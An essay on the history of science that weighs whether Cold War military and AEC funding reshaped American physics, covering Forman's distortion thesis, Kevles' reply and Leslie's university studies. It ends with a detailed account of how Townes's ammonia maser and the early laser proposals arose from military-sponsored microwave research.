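# Did Cold War military funding change the content of American physics?

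## Who paid for American physics after 1940, and what is the dispute about?

For about a quarter of a century after the Second World War, most of the money for physics research at American universities came from the armed services and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that ran the country's nuclear weapons complex. Before 1940, hardly any had come from the military. Historians agree on this but dispute whether the source of the money changed what physicists studied or how they studied it. The dispute in its present form dates from 1987, when the historian Paul Forman published the article "Behind quantum electronics". Another historian, Daniel Kevles, published the best-known reply in 1990.

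### Patrons before the war

In the 1920s, physics professors who needed new apparatus asked their university or a foundation for it. The largest donor, according to Charles Weiner's *Physics in the Great Depression*, was the General Education Board, a Rockefeller charity that gave $19 million to science departments at leading universities between 1925 and 1932. Rockefeller money also paid for the fellowships that kept many new PhDs in research. Companies such as General Electric and Bell Telephone hired physicists to work in their own laboratories.

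This arrangement broke down in the Depression. In 1933–34, the physics department at the University of Illinois had half its former operating funds and no money for new equipment. Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), pressed for federal support, but even before military patronage, many scientists feared that government money would bring government control. The advisory board that Compton chaired had achieved little when it closed in 1935.

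By 1940 conditions had improved, but the scale was still tiny by today's standards. According to *Science: The Endless Frontier* (Bush, 1945), American colleges and universities spent $31 million on research in all the sciences that year, while industry and government together spent $309 million. Weiner puts the American physics profession in spring 1941 at about 4,600 people, half of them with doctorates.

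### The war and the new agencies

Vannevar Bush, an electrical engineer, headed the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which organized civilian science for the war. The office placed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities, worth about $7.4 billion in 2020 money, according to Axios' *The long-term gains of Big Science* (2020). Physicists at MIT's Radiation Laboratory developed radar, and others built the atomic bomb in the Army's Manhattan Project. In both projects, theorists, experimenters and engineers worked together in very large teams. Peter Galison (1988), in *Physics Between War and Peace*, argues that physicists modeled their plans for peacetime research on the radar and bomb projects.

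In November 1944, while the war was still on, Harvard set up a committee on expanding the physical sciences. The physicist Edwin Kemble told it that spectroscopy, Harvard's old specialty, had reached diminishing returns. He wanted nuclear and solid-state physics, more theorists, money to run a cyclotron, and a new electronics building. He wrote to Harvard's president that national safety required a stronger scientific base for engineering, and that universities could best help by doing pure science. No military research office had asked for any of this. A defender of the physicists can cite Kemble's list as proof that they chose their own direction, though a critic can answer that the war had already shaped their choices.

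Bush's report of July 1945 asked Congress for a single civilian agency to fund basic research, with universities controlling its methods and scope. The agency was also to support research on new weapons. Five years of argument followed. Senator Harley Kilgore thought that a few elite institutions had run wartime science for themselves and wanted something more democratic, according to the historical survey *Science after 1940* (1998). The mathematician Hyman Bass recalls in *Interview with Hyman Bass* (2025) that President Truman vetoed one version of the agency because it would have been too independent of the government. The National Science Foundation (NSF) was founded in 1950, and its budget for 1952 was $3.5 million.

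Meanwhile the armed services and the AEC had filled the gap. The Navy opened its Office of Naval Research (ONR) in 1946 and began paying for university science with few conditions; Bass says that the NSF later copied ONR's culture. The Army and the Air Force also ran programs, and all three services came under the new Department of Defense. At MIT the wartime radar laboratory continued as the Research Laboratory of Electronics, with $600,000 a year from ONR and the Army. The AEC, which took over the Manhattan Project's plants and laboratories, paid for most of the big particle accelerators. Some physicists wanted to keep this arrangement even after 1950. Lee DuBridge, who had directed the radar laboratory, called the NSF "wholly unsuitable for the support of large research projects at large research centers".

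### How a research contract worked

A professor wrote a proposal, often after sounding out the agency's program officer for the field, and other scientists judged it. The agency then signed a contract with the university and paid for salaries, equipment and overhead, meaning general laboratory expenses such as buildings, heating and bookkeeping. The professor reported on progress and, unless the work was secret, published the results with a line thanking the sponsor. Most of these arrangements, including expert review, overhead and patent rules, were established by the wartime contracts, according to Hayadan's *America in a test tube 3*.

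Formally, physicists chose their own topics and the agency decided which physicists to fund. This could leave them considerable freedom. According to Physics Today's *Cold war science*, half of ONR's research and development money in the 1950s went to nonmilitary research, mostly at universities. At Princeton, Robert Dicke's group tested theories of gravity, a subject far removed from weapons, with money from the Army Signal Corps in the late 1950s and from ONR through the 1960s, alongside NSF support. *Robert Dicke and the naissance of experimental gravity physics, 1957-1967* (2016) reports that the group often started a new line of work before telling the sponsor.

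But even an agency that never gives orders decides which proposals to fund and how generously, and physicists with a laboratory to keep running notice which ones succeed. The research in a field can change a great deal this way while each physicist in it feels free. Dicke's experience is good evidence about one group's freedom, but we can't infer much from it about the direction of physics as a whole.

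The paperwork is also a poor guide to whether the research changed. Dorothy Gilford, who ran ONR's mathematics division, recalled in *A Conversation with Dorothy Gilford* (2007) that a congressman once declared the honeymoon with basic research over. In response, she stopped recommending projects that lacked a statement of their relevance to the Navy. The next year, budget officials cut the physics division but spared mathematics, where every file had such a statement. The mathematics itself was presumably much the same as before, but a historian who counted these statements would see a sharp turn toward military work.

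In 1948 the AEC's panel of outside scientific advisers held that physics needed only one accelerator in the new range of a billion electron volts, but the commission built two to avoid hurting physicists' morale. A memo of July 1951 proposed building one accelerator for every five nuclear physicists willing and able to use one, five being the size of an effective team, or else two a year for as long as the international situation stayed as it was. *Cold War Classroom* (Kaiser 2020, slides) describes both cases. This suggests that the AEC was funding a reserve of trained physicists at least as much as results, and so could have a military reason to fund an experiment with no conceivable military use.

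### The funding figures

The numbers that recur in this debate come from Forman's article, and David Kaiser (2020), a historian of physics at MIT, reviewed them in a lecture. Between 1938 and 1953, US spending on basic physics research grew roughly 25-fold in real terms. Defense-related agencies provided 96% of the money for academic physics research in 1949 and 98% in 1954. Kaiser finds the 1954 figure more striking because the NSF, a civilian funder, had opened in between, yet the defense share of a fast-growing total still rose.

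If these figures describe the same pool of money, non-defense funding in 1954 was 2% of a budget about 25 times the prewar one, or half of what physics had received from all sources in 1938. Either universities and foundations had cut their spending on physics research by half or more, or the percentages leave out some of what universities paid from their own funds. The exact values are therefore uncertain, but the general picture does not depend on them, and Forman's chief critic, Kevles, shares it. In *Cold war and hot physics*, Kevles writes that the federal government was spending about $1 billion a year on research and development by the late 1940s, mainly through the Department of Defense and the AEC, and that the Korean War pushed the level permanently higher.

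A more serious question is whether the AEC should count as defense, as it does in both of Forman's percentages. There is a good case for including it, since the commission made the country's nuclear weapons and, as the 1951 memo shows, watched the international situation when it planned accelerators. But Congress had made the AEC a civilian agency, and its accelerators served physicists who were looking for new particles. Without the AEC, the defense share falls, most of all in particle physics. Nearly all the money would still come from the federal government, but the claim that the military paid for almost everything would have to be weakened. *Retreating from Science*, by the economists Gross, Sampat and Zhang (2026), looks at the Department of Defense alone and still ranks it as the most important funder of university research in the physical sciences and engineering between 1945 and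 1970.

### Basic research, applied research and the branches of physics

Forman's series concern "basic" research, and much of the argument depends on what that word means. In ordinary use, basic research aims at knowledge and applied research at a practical result. Arthur Laufer compared two official definitions. The NSF defined basic research as work done "without regard to the ultimate application of the results", while the Department of Defense required only that it be "directed toward an increase of knowledge in science". A physicist might measure how electrons move through a semiconductor crystal, knowing that the Army wants better radio sets. This is basic research by the Department's definition, but it may not be by the NSF's, depending on what the physicist has in mind. Bush's report had spread a phrase similar to the NSF's, that basic science proceeds without thought of practical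 ends. Stokes remarks in *Completing the Bush Model* that many readers have wanted to take this phrase for a definition.

Neither wording mentions the sponsor's reasons. A physicist may care only about the crystal while the Army cares only about the radio, so the physicist could call the project basic and the Army could call the same project applied. Part of the historians' dispute is therefore whether a given piece of Cold War physics was "really" basic, and they can't settle that with a budget table that uses the label.

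The answer also depends on which field of physics a historian studies. High-energy physics, or particle physics, smashes particles together in accelerators to find out what matter is made of. *Big Science and the Large Hadron Collider* (2011) points out that it received generous public funding despite having few foreseeable uses, because officials saw it as the heir to the science behind the bomb. Solid-state physics studies matter in bulk, such as metals and crystals, and had obvious value for electronics. Quantum electronics, which includes the maser and the laser, uses transitions between the quantum states of atoms and molecules to generate, amplify or measure radiation. Many of the military's hopes for better radar and communications rested on it. A historian will therefore find the military's interests close to the daily work in quantum electronics, but mostly in the reasons for the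 budget in particle physics.

### The two positions

Forman's claim, here called the distortion thesis, is that defense money redirected American physics toward applied work and techniques while physicists went on believing they were free. In his view, physicists became interested in what their patrons found useful and described the resulting work as fundamental science, without the military having to dictate topics.

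The reply associated with Kevles, here called the mutual-use view, is that both sides got what they wanted: the state got weapons, advice and trained people, and physicists got machines, students and influence in Washington. Physics became more diverse, as both particle physics and the fields close to military technology flourished. Kevles also doubts that there was ever a "true" physics from which military money could have diverted the field.

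Some of the dispute comes from treating four separate questions as one. The first is whether the amount of money changed. It grew enormously, and the profession grew with it. According to Kaiser (2012), in *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas*, the number of new physics doctorates per year doubled every 1.7 years between 1945 and 1951. The second is whether the source of the money changed. It shifted from universities, foundations and industry to the federal government, and mostly to agencies with a defense mission, although the size of that majority depends on how one classifies the AEC. Physicists at the time openly acknowledged the connection to defense. Phelps and Pollard (1956), in *Physics, physicists, and security*, wrote that a great part of American physical research over the previous fifteen years had been related to national security "in one way or another".

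Historians can't tell from budget figures whether the content of physics changed, so they have to look at what physicists worked on, what they taught and what they dropped. They must also separate the effect of the money's source from the effect of its amount, because a field that grows 25-fold would probably change under any patron.

Another question is whether the change was bad. An essay in the magazine Berfrois, written nearly a quarter of a century after the Soviet collapse, criticized American scholars of the Cold War for still slipping easily into "attributions of heroism and blame". The word "distortion" encourages such judgments because it implies that physics would otherwise have taken its proper form. Anyone who uses the word should describe that form and say who would have paid for it.

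## What did Paul Forman argue, and on what evidence?

Paul Forman was a curator at the National Museum of American History in Washington when he published "Behind quantum electronics", an article of about eighty pages. Its subtitle, "National security as basis for physical research in the United States, 1940–1960", summarizes the argument. The article's argument is separate from Forman's better-known 1971 thesis that physicists in Weimar Germany gave up strict causality partly to adapt to a public culture hostile to it.

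Forman's distortion thesis, as Schweber (2014) restates it in *Writing the Biography of Hans Bethe*, is that physicists eagerly accepted defense money, that the money then changed the direction of their research and often its aims, and that they adapted by cultivating a "false consciousness", a Marxist term for a sincere but mistaken view of one's own position. Forman could establish where the money came from by counting, but he needed other kinds of evidence for the other claims.

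### From the money to the choice of problems

Forman compiled almost every available statistic on American physics, including the membership of the American Physical Society, the number of articles in the main journals and the research budget. All of these began to grow exponentially during World War II and kept growing afterward, as Kaiser (2020) notes. Forman then broke the budget down by source and found that defense agencies supplied nearly all of it.

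These figures are the firmest part of the argument, apart from the problem of how to classify the AEC. But they would look the same if every physicist in 1954 had just been doing more of the research he would have done with foundation money. To show that the funding changed what physicists studied, Forman had to show why the agencies paid and how their reasons affected the research.

Officials left plenty of documents explaining why they funded physics. They wanted better electronics and weapons, a reserve of trained people, and experts they could call on. Few historians on either side of the debate would deny this.

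The effect on research is much harder to show. According to da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov's account of Forman's work in *Convergence in Cold War Physics* (2019), military money, together with the equipment and habits that physicists brought back from wartime projects, helped determine which questions they thought important and which they thought they could answer. Suppose a physicist spent the war on radar. He has microwave parts, knows how to use them, and has former colleagues in Navy laboratories. He will probably find a problem that draws on all of this more attractive than one that draws on none of it. A Navy program officer will probably agree, but the physicist can sincerely report that he chose the problem himself.

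Here Forman relied on case histories and on his own judgment of what counts as fundamental physics, which other historians may not share. Weisel (2008), in *Properties and Phenomena*, distinguishes two ideas of basic physics. Particle physicists and cosmologists hold what he calls the "Big Questions" conception, the search for the ultimate constituents of matter and the origin of the universe. Solid-state and plasma physicists also call their work basic, but they mean that it uses known laws to explain how some kind of matter behaves. Measuring how a ruby crystal absorbs and emits microwaves is basic research to a solid-state physicist but mostly a technical matter to a particle physicist. Historians looking at the same American physics papers from the 1950s will therefore see a turn away from fundamentals if they adopt the particle physicist's standard, or an expansion of basic research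 if they adopt the other. Counting more papers won't settle the question, because historians have to choose a standard to classify the papers before they can count them.

Forman's claim was about the questions physicists asked. He did not accuse them of bending the answers, so some later criticism is less damaging than it looks. Heyck and Kaiser (2010), in *New Perspectives on Science and the Cold War*, caution that patronage did not determine the outcomes of research. One of their examples is a military-funded study of Soviet refugees, which concluded that the Soviet system was more stable and more popular than American leaders wanted to believe. That is good evidence that the researchers were honest, but they were still studying a subject the military wanted to know about.

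### Why Forman chose quantum electronics

Einstein laid out the physical basis of the maser and the laser in 1917, as Invention & Technology's *Amazing Light* recounts. An excited atom can give off light spontaneously, but incoming radiation of the right frequency can also make it emit, which strengthens the incoming wave. Physicists did not build an amplifier on this principle until the 1950s. The delay fits Forman's argument. Physicists had the theory before the war, and the war added microwave equipment, people trained to use it, and armed services that wanted to generate shorter wavelengths than existing radar could.

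The field's name also has a military connection. The ONR asked Charles Townes, the Columbia University physicist whose group built the first maser, to organize a conference on the technological uses of quantum resonances. Townes assembled a committee, which scheduled the meeting for September 1959 and chose the title "Quantum Electronics–Resonance Phenomena".

Townes also suited Forman's argument because he did unclassified research at a university and believed in pure science. Military influence at a weapons laboratory would have surprised nobody. According to da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov, Forman showed that projects such as masers and atomic clocks depended on military funds and mattered to defense planners. These projects were often the "unclassified tip" of a much larger defense project that used the same equipment in the same laboratory.

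Quantum electronics is therefore a demanding test of Forman's claim that military patronage could affect open academic research by people who thought of themselves as pure scientists. But it is an easy test of his conclusions about American physics in general, because few fields of physics were closer to what the military wanted. An effect found here may not appear in particle physics, gravitation or other fields, so historians still have to examine those. Even in quantum electronics the evidence is mixed. Joan Bromberg, in *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006), found that the same people worked on military devices and fundamental questions at the same time.

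### How patrons could steer research without giving orders

The most obvious channel was the choice of which problems to fund. In a remark that Schweber quotes, the historian John Heilbron said that physicists who worried about their purity obtained perhaps 5% of the military's research and development money for what they considered basic research. He said they overlooked the other 95%, which supported their colleagues and students in applied projects. His estimate is compatible with the report in *Physics Today* that half of ONR's money went to nonmilitary research, since ONR was only one of the military's research agencies.

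Heilbron's remark usefully shifts attention from the single grant to the whole profession. A professor's own contract might have no conditions attached, but if most of his students left to build radar sets, the profession would have changed even if he had not. However, the 95% is not all physics, since much of it went to engineers developing aircraft and missiles. Also, a physicist who takes a job designing radar knows he is doing applied work, so his case can't support the claim that physicists were deceiving themselves.

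Galison points to another channel, the surplus war equipment that physicists took into their peacetime laboratories. Radar engineers had built generators and detectors for wavelengths of around a centimeter, a range in which many molecules absorb radiation. After the war, physicists used these parts to measure the absorption very precisely. Townes came to the maser from this field, called microwave spectroscopy. Work with the equipment led to advances in basic physics as well as devices. In 1947 Willis Lamb and Robert Retherford at Columbia used microwaves to measure a tiny difference between two energy levels of hydrogen, and theorists had to rework the quantum theory of light and matter to explain it.

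Physicists also learned what the military needed by advising it. Many consulted for the services during term and joined summer studies, where a group of scientists spent some weeks on one military problem, such as defending shipping against submarines. A physicist who spent those weeks hearing what naval officers couldn't detect may well have come home with a research idea. To show that this happened, a historian would need cases in which a topic first appeared in a physicist's notebooks or proposals after such a study. Influence could also run the other way, with physicists telling the government what it should want. Kevles notes that civilian scientists gained access to the White House through the Science Advisory Committee, created in 1951, and helped to speed up the missile program.

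Secrecy affected who could work on a subject and when others heard about it. Weisel's history of plasma physics, the study of ionized gases, gives an example from outside quantum electronics. The government kept research on controlled fusion secret from 1951 to 1958, partly because a working reactor might produce material for bombs. At secret meetings in 1955, four theorists at Princeton presented a general method for finding out whether a plasma is stable. They published it openly only three years later. The method applied to many kinds of fusion machine, and plasma physicists regarded such results as basic, so in this case secrecy delayed fundamental work but did not prevent it.

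Secrecy also distorts any measure of a field based on its publications. If a laboratory does both open and classified work, only the open work reaches the journals, so its research looks purer than it was. Forman's counts of articles have this weakness. The missing reports were presumably the more military ones, so his counts would understate the military influence he was trying to show.

### "The illusion of autonomy"

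Forman's article is best known for concluding that American physicists had only "the illusion of autonomy" in their basic research under military sponsorship, and that they were "far more used by rather than ...". Wang quotes both phrases in *The politics of big science in the Cold War*.

Showing that physicists were under an illusion requires evidence of what they believed and a reason to think it false. The evidence of their belief would be what they said at the time about how they chose their problems, such as Townes's commitment to pure science. But physicists knew who was paying them and why. Lee DuBridge, the former director of the radar laboratory, spoke of basic research living "from the crumbs that fall from the table of a weapon development program". Phelps and Pollard were just as open about the connection in 1956. The supposed illusion must therefore have been about whether the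 sponsor's interests had affected physicists' own sense of what was worth doing, which is much harder for a historian to observe.

To show that the belief was false, a historian would have to find that physicists' choices followed their sponsors' interests and that the physicists would have chosen differently without those sponsors. The historian could follow individual physicists from before their first military contract to some years after it, look for promising topics that declined because no agency was interested in them, or study physicists who tried to keep military concerns out of their work.

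Cornell's Laboratory of Nuclear Studies is a good example of this last kind. The theorist Hans Bethe, who had headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, came back to Cornell with a strong bargaining position. Schweber describes how Bethe and his colleague Robert Bacher negotiated a laboratory that would pursue high-energy physics for its own sake and leave applications to other departments. Chicago, Iowa and MIT set up broader laboratories that included engineers, chemists or metallurgists. So a university could make a different choice, at least if it had someone like Bethe. Yet in 1950 the laboratory's director, Robert Wilson, who had cut his ties with weapons work after Los Alamos, designed a mobile electron-beam gun for destroying atomic bombs. No sponsor had to order this. A defender of Forman could cite it as proof of how far national security had entered physicists' thinking. It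 could equally show that Wilson, like many people in 1950, was afraid of a Soviet attack.

Another possible comparison is with the Soviet Union, where Alexander Prokhorov and Nikolai Basov developed the maser independently in Moscow. Townes learned of their work in 1955, when Prokhorov presented the theory at a conference in England and Townes announced that his own group already had a working maser. As da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov emphasize, the Soviet state had militarized its physics too, and Prokhorov's group had taken up microwave spectroscopy as part of a broader effort to catch up with the Americans. We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether physicists would have built a maser in the 1950s without a military patron. The Russians did show some independence in how they thought about the device, which they understood differently from Townes. They relied on a theory of oscillations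 that their teachers had developed from radio research before the war.

### "Far more used by rather than using"

Whether physicists were used is a separate question from whether they were autonomous. They could have chosen their problems freely and still gained less than the military did, or had very little freedom and benefited from the arrangement. Relevant evidence would include who proposed a project, whose reasons prevailed, what each side received, and whether either side could have refused.

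Wang's history of the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center gives unusually full evidence of this kind. In April 1957, Stanford physicists asked the AEC, the Department of Defense and the NSF for a two-mile electron accelerator, which they estimated would cost $78 million to build and $14 million a year to run. Their proposal said little about why the public should pay, apart from the machine's unique value to high-energy physics. Officials had to justify the spending more carefully. Under its chairman Lewis Strauss, the AEC always cited the Cold War when it defended accelerator spending to Congress, and in 1956 it decided to build a large machine near Chicago to stay ahead of the Soviets in accelerator energy. Physicists could go on talking about pure research because officials in Washington were making the national-security argument for them, which fits Forman's picture very well.

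But in the same episode, physicists also used the state. Wolfgang Panofsky, one of the leaders of the Stanford group, kept in touch with contacts at the agencies, sat on government advisory panels and, from 1958, consulted for the President's Science Advisory Committee, which backed the project. In May 1959 President Eisenhower announced that he would ask Congress for $100 million to build the accelerator. The physicists were about to get the machine they wanted for particle physics, and the government hoped to demonstrate American scientific strength after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, so it is hard to say that either side was exploiting the other.

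The accelerator comes from the end of Forman's period, and Wang points out that both Forman and Kevles mainly studied the years before Sputnik. Physicists may have had less bargaining power in 1950. Still, Forman wrote "far more", which compares amounts, and nobody has proposed a unit for comparing a particle accelerator with a gain in national prestige. This step in the argument depends more than any other on the historian's own view of what physicists ought to have wanted.

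### Forman's papers of the 1990s

Forman returned to the subject in several papers in the following decade. Two of them were about the maser: the article "Inventing the Maser in Postwar America" (1992) and *Into quantum electronics* (1996), a chapter of more than sixty pages. The chapter's subtitle calls the maser a "gadget" of Cold War America. Physicists at Los Alamos had used that word for the atomic bomb, and it suggests a continuity between wartime weapons work and what Townes did at Columbia. Because these two papers study one device and the laboratory around it, they can show how military interests entered daily research, which national budget figures can't. They are weaker evidence about physicists elsewhere.

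In 1995 Forman published a survey, with some 500 references, of how physicists used radar technology just after the war. It covers radio astronomy, particle accelerators, the magnetic resonance of atomic nuclei, the electrical resistance of metals at high frequencies, and a wave of heat that travels through very cold liquid helium. Forman also included ideas that came with the hardware. Radar operators had to pick out a faint echo from random noise, and the signal-to-noise ratio became a basic concept in designing physics experiments.

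This survey is also Forman's most careful attempt to define autonomy in a way that a historian can check. He asked whether physicists after the war continued the research they had already been pursuing or changed direction. For a baseline, he first surveyed the prewar research that had needed the highest radio frequencies then available. If physicists were already trying to measure something in 1938 and measured it with radar parts in 1947, they were following their own program with better tools, but if they took up a problem only because the parts were available, they had changed direction.

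The method improves on the 1987 article, but a break in continuity would still not show that the military caused it. Scientists also change direction when they get a new instrument from a civilian source, as astronomers did with the telescope. And the radar hardware came from the Second World War, so physicists would have had the surplus parts, and the skill to use them, even if all military funding had stopped in 1946. Finding radar technology everywhere in postwar physics shows that the war affected physics, but not that Cold War military funding did.

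### Stuart Leslie on MIT and Stanford

While Forman wrote about physics as a discipline, the historian Stuart Leslie studied two universities in *The Cold War and American Science* (1993) and covered engineering as well as physics. His article on Stanford had appeared in the same 1987 journal issue as Forman's. Leslie argued that the military "set the paradigm for postwar American science" in many disciplines. He meant that military technology defined the critical problems for a generation of scientists and engineers, and so affected what they studied, what they built and where they found jobs.

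Leslie's evidence is mostly institutional. The armed forces added large sums for applied and classified research to their existing university contracts and paid for new laboratories that universities managed. *Science policy and the Cold War*, an essay on the book, lists his examples: MIT's Lincoln Laboratory for air defense, Berkeley's Livermore laboratory for nuclear weapons, and Stanford's Applied Electronics Laboratory for military communications and countermeasures. These laboratories left buildings, payrolls and contracts, so Leslie could document the military's presence without judging what physicists privately believed. According to Weisel, he concluded that by the 1950s MIT had become "a university polarized around the military" and that military sponsors virtually directed Stanford's academic program.

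Leslie also examined the military's influence on education. He acknowledged that MIT had profited enormously from military money and had used it to build highly regarded engineering programs. But he thought the requirements of the national security state had also set the pattern for how MIT taught engineers. If he was right, the effect could outlast the contracts, because graduates would take this approach to industry and other universities. This is an important addition to Forman's argument, which was mainly about research.

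However, MIT and Stanford were among the universities most heavily involved with the military, so Leslie's choice of them has the same limitation as Forman's choice of quantum electronics. Leslie also included engineering, which changes the question. Engineers are supposed to work on applications, so the complaint against military money in their case must be that it favored the wrong ones, such as missile guidance over civilian products. That complaint is reasonable, but it differs from saying that physicists had abandoned fundamental research. Roger Geiger, another historian of American universities, thought both Leslie and Forman exaggerated the harm.

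The experience of Stanford's physicists is a reason for some caution about the word "directed". ONR paid for a series of four electron accelerators there before the two-mile machine. Robert Hofstadter used one in the early 1950s to study how electrons scatter, and he won a Nobel Prize for that work in 1961. Wang found that when the Stanford group was looking for a sponsor for the two-mile machine, they privately preferred ONR to the civilian AEC because the Navy's office tended to give universities more autonomy.

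## How did military contracts lead to the maser and the laser?

Radar sends out radio waves and detects their echoes. Shorter waves give a sharper picture and allow smaller equipment, so engineers in the Second World War kept reducing the wavelength. British sets operated at 10 centimeters, and American physicists got down to 3. Invention & Technology recounts that at the next step, 1.25 centimeters, the range unexpectedly fell from 75–100 miles to about 15. Something in the air, probably water vapor, was absorbing the waves, so the armed services needed to know which wavelengths a water molecule absorbs.

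When the war ended, physicists took this kind of question back to their universities. Surplus radar parts were cheap, and microwave spectroscopy grew very fast. In 1948, one of its pioneers knew of one paper from before the war and at least 100 published since. Ammonia was a favorite subject because it absorbs strongly at a wavelength of about 1.25 centimeters, at which the newest radar parts worked.

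Most molecules, however, absorb microwaves most strongly at wavelengths of a few millimeters or less, and nobody had a good source of such waves. The military wanted one too, because millimeter-wave radar could fit into a missile, a tank or a submarine. Da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov add that the services hoped for more secret short-range communications. The usual generators were vacuum tubes, which were very hard to build small enough for millimeter waves and even harder to keep cool.

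### The Columbia Radiation Laboratory

Columbia University set up its Radiation Laboratory in 1942 to develop tubes for radar with a wavelength of one centimeter. After the war the Army Signal Corps, which handled the Army's communications, gave it $250,000 a year to continue microwave research in the physics department. Hecht's *Postwar Employment Bubble Bursts* reports that this was enough for a staff of 20, nearly as many graduate students, and summer pay for several professors. The laboratory was part of a joint program of the three armed services that also supported the former radar laboratory at MIT. According to MIT News' *Lab's funding stemmed from postwar government contract*, the MIT contract of March 1946 supplied surplus equipment as well as money.

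Charles Townes, who headed the Columbia laboratory from 1950 to 1952, had to design radar systems at Bell Telephone Laboratories during the war, when he would rather have done new science. In the Nobel Prize's interview *Charles H. Townes* (2001), he recalled that he had gone to Bell "somewhat reluctantly" because he couldn't find the right university job in the Depression. But he learned a great deal from the radar work, and said that the maser "really grew out of that".

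In 1950 ONR asked Townes to assemble a small group of experts from universities, government and industry to study how to generate millimeter waves. They visited laboratories around the country but found no good ideas. Early on April 26, 1951, before a group meeting in Washington, Townes sat on a park bench and went through the methods that had failed.

The maser began with a Navy committee, but Townes had also been trying to produce short waves for his own study of molecules. In 2001 he insisted that he "wasn't worried about applications". He was recalling events from fifty years earlier, and the group he chaired in 1951 existed because the Navy was interested in applications. His statement is still believable as an account of what interested him most.

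### How the ammonia maser worked

On the bench, Townes considered getting the waves from molecules. A molecule can have only certain energies. A passing wave of the right frequency can lift it from a lower energy state to an upper one, and the wave loses energy. If the molecule is already in the upper state, the same wave sets off the stimulated emission that Einstein had described, and the molecule adds energy to the wave, in step with it.

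A given wave is just as likely to lift a lower-state molecule as to bring down an upper-state one. Whether the wave grows or fades therefore depends on which state holds more molecules. In an ordinary gas at temperature T, the ratio is

N(upper) / N(lower) = e^(−hf/kT)

where f is the frequency of the wave, and h and k are the constants of Planck and Boltzmann. The ratio is always less than one, so an ordinary gas always absorbs. For ammonia at room temperature and a wavelength of 1.25 centimeters, hf/kT is about 0.004, which means about 996 molecules in the upper state for every 1,000 in the lower. Heating the gas brings the numbers closer together but can never reverse them. Physicists call the reversed condition a population inversion. Edward Purcell and Robert Pound at Harvard had recently produced one in a crystal of lithium fluoride, without any device in mind.

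Townes planned to get his inversion by sorting the molecules. In ammonia, a nitrogen atom sits above a triangle of three hydrogen atoms and can pass through to the other side. This motion gives the molecule two closely spaced energy states. When a beam of ammonia passes through an uneven electric field, molecules in the lower state swerve to the side while those in the upper state carry on, so nearly all the molecules that reach the far end are in the upper state.

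Even these molecules would amplify a wave only slightly in a single pass. Joseph Weber, a former Navy engineer who had worked on radar countermeasures, independently thought of a stimulated-emission amplifier but dropped the idea for this reason. Townes knew from his radar work that engineers strengthen a signal by feeding an amplifier's output back into it. He decided to send the molecules through a metal cavity of the right size to reflect the wave back and forth past fresh molecules. Once the molecules supply more energy than the cavity loses, the amplifier becomes a generator that sustains the wave without any input.

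Townes gave the project to a postdoctoral fellow, Herbert Zeiger, and a doctoral student, James Gordon. At first he wanted to use ammonia made with heavy hydrogen, which would give waves of half a millimeter. Calculations soon showed that a cavity for such short waves would lose too much energy. The group changed to ordinary ammonia at 1.25 centimeters, a wavelength for which they could buy detectors and other parts. Good generators for that wavelength were also already on sale, and the maser would no longer provide the millimeter waves that both the Navy and the spectroscopists wanted, but the group continued in order to show that the principle worked. In 1953 they also planned for the apparatus to serve as a spectrometer and amplifier, so that Gordon would have something for his thesis if it never generated waves.

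The pressure to stop came from other physicists. Isidor Rabi and Polykarp Kusch, the former and current chairmen of the department, told Townes that he was wasting the university's money, although the Army largely funded the laboratory. Townes had tenure and refused. By Townes's account, Gordon got the device to oscillate about three months later, in April 1954. It produced about a hundredth of a microwatt. The group called it a maser, for microwave amplification by stimulated emission of radiation.

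The maser produced only a hundredth of a microwatt, too little to run a radar. But its frequency was extremely steady, and as an amplifier it added very little noise to a weak signal. It was also a good spectrometer, and the group's first paper reported previously unseen detail in the spectrum of ammonia.

### The solid-state maser

In 1956 Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard proposed a maser that used a solid crystal instead of a beam. He explains the idea in *Physical Review Records the Birth of the Laser Era* (1993). The magnetic ions in the crystal have three energy levels, with level 1 the lowest. A strong "pump" wave drives ions between levels 1 and 3 until both hold the same number. This creates an inversion between levels 3 and 2 if level 2 holds fewer ions than each of the other levels, or between levels 2 and 1 if it holds more. The inversion can last indefinitely while the pump stays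 on.

Herbert Scovil and his coworkers at Bell Laboratories built such a maser within months. Bloembergen wanted a low-noise amplifier that could run continuously, which appealed to both astronomers and the military. In 1957 Townes and two Columbia colleagues mounted a ruby maser on the 50-foot antenna of the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington, the first use of a maser amplifier in radio astronomy. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson of Bell Laboratories later used one when they discovered the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Other masers went into the Distant Early Warning radars. Theodore Maiman of the Hughes Aircraft Company designed a compact ruby maser for the Signal Corps. It needed only liquid nitrogen for cooling instead of the much colder liquid helium.

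Cheaper semiconductor amplifiers were good enough for most purposes, so masers remained in use mainly where extreme sensitivity was needed, such as in radio astronomy and satellite communications.

### From microwaves to light

Early in 1957 a staff member of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, the Air Force's counterpart to ONR, suggested that Townes and other senior Columbia physicists try to build masers for shorter wavelengths. *The Birth of the Laser* (Bromberg, 1988) gives two reasons this looked unpromising. Excited atoms emit spontaneously much faster at high frequencies, so a maser might need an impractical amount of power to keep enough of them excited. Existing masers also had cavities about as large as the wavelength, and nobody could make one small enough for infrared light.

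That September Townes worked through the equations and found that the number of excited atoms required hardly depended on the wavelength, so there was no need to proceed step by step through the millimeter range. Visible light, with waves some 25,000 times shorter than those of the ammonia maser, might even be easier because physicists already had good techniques for handling it. Townes also gave up the tiny cavity for one much larger than the wavelength.

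In a large cavity, waves can build up in many directions and at several frequencies. Arthur Schawlow, Townes's brother-in-law at Bell Laboratories, proposed a long tube with mirrors at the ends and transparent sides. Light traveling along the tube would bounce between the mirrors and grow stronger, while light going in other directions would escape. Townes and Schawlow published their design in December 1958, after AT&T, which owned Bell Laboratories, had applied for a patent.

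Townes had meanwhile asked the Air Force office for money to build such a device with potassium vapor. In his July 1958 proposal, he said it could be used for high-resolution spectroscopy and for measuring length precisely. He had approval by September, and a scientist at the agency thought this might have been its fastest contract ever. Money for electronics research was plentiful after Sputnik.

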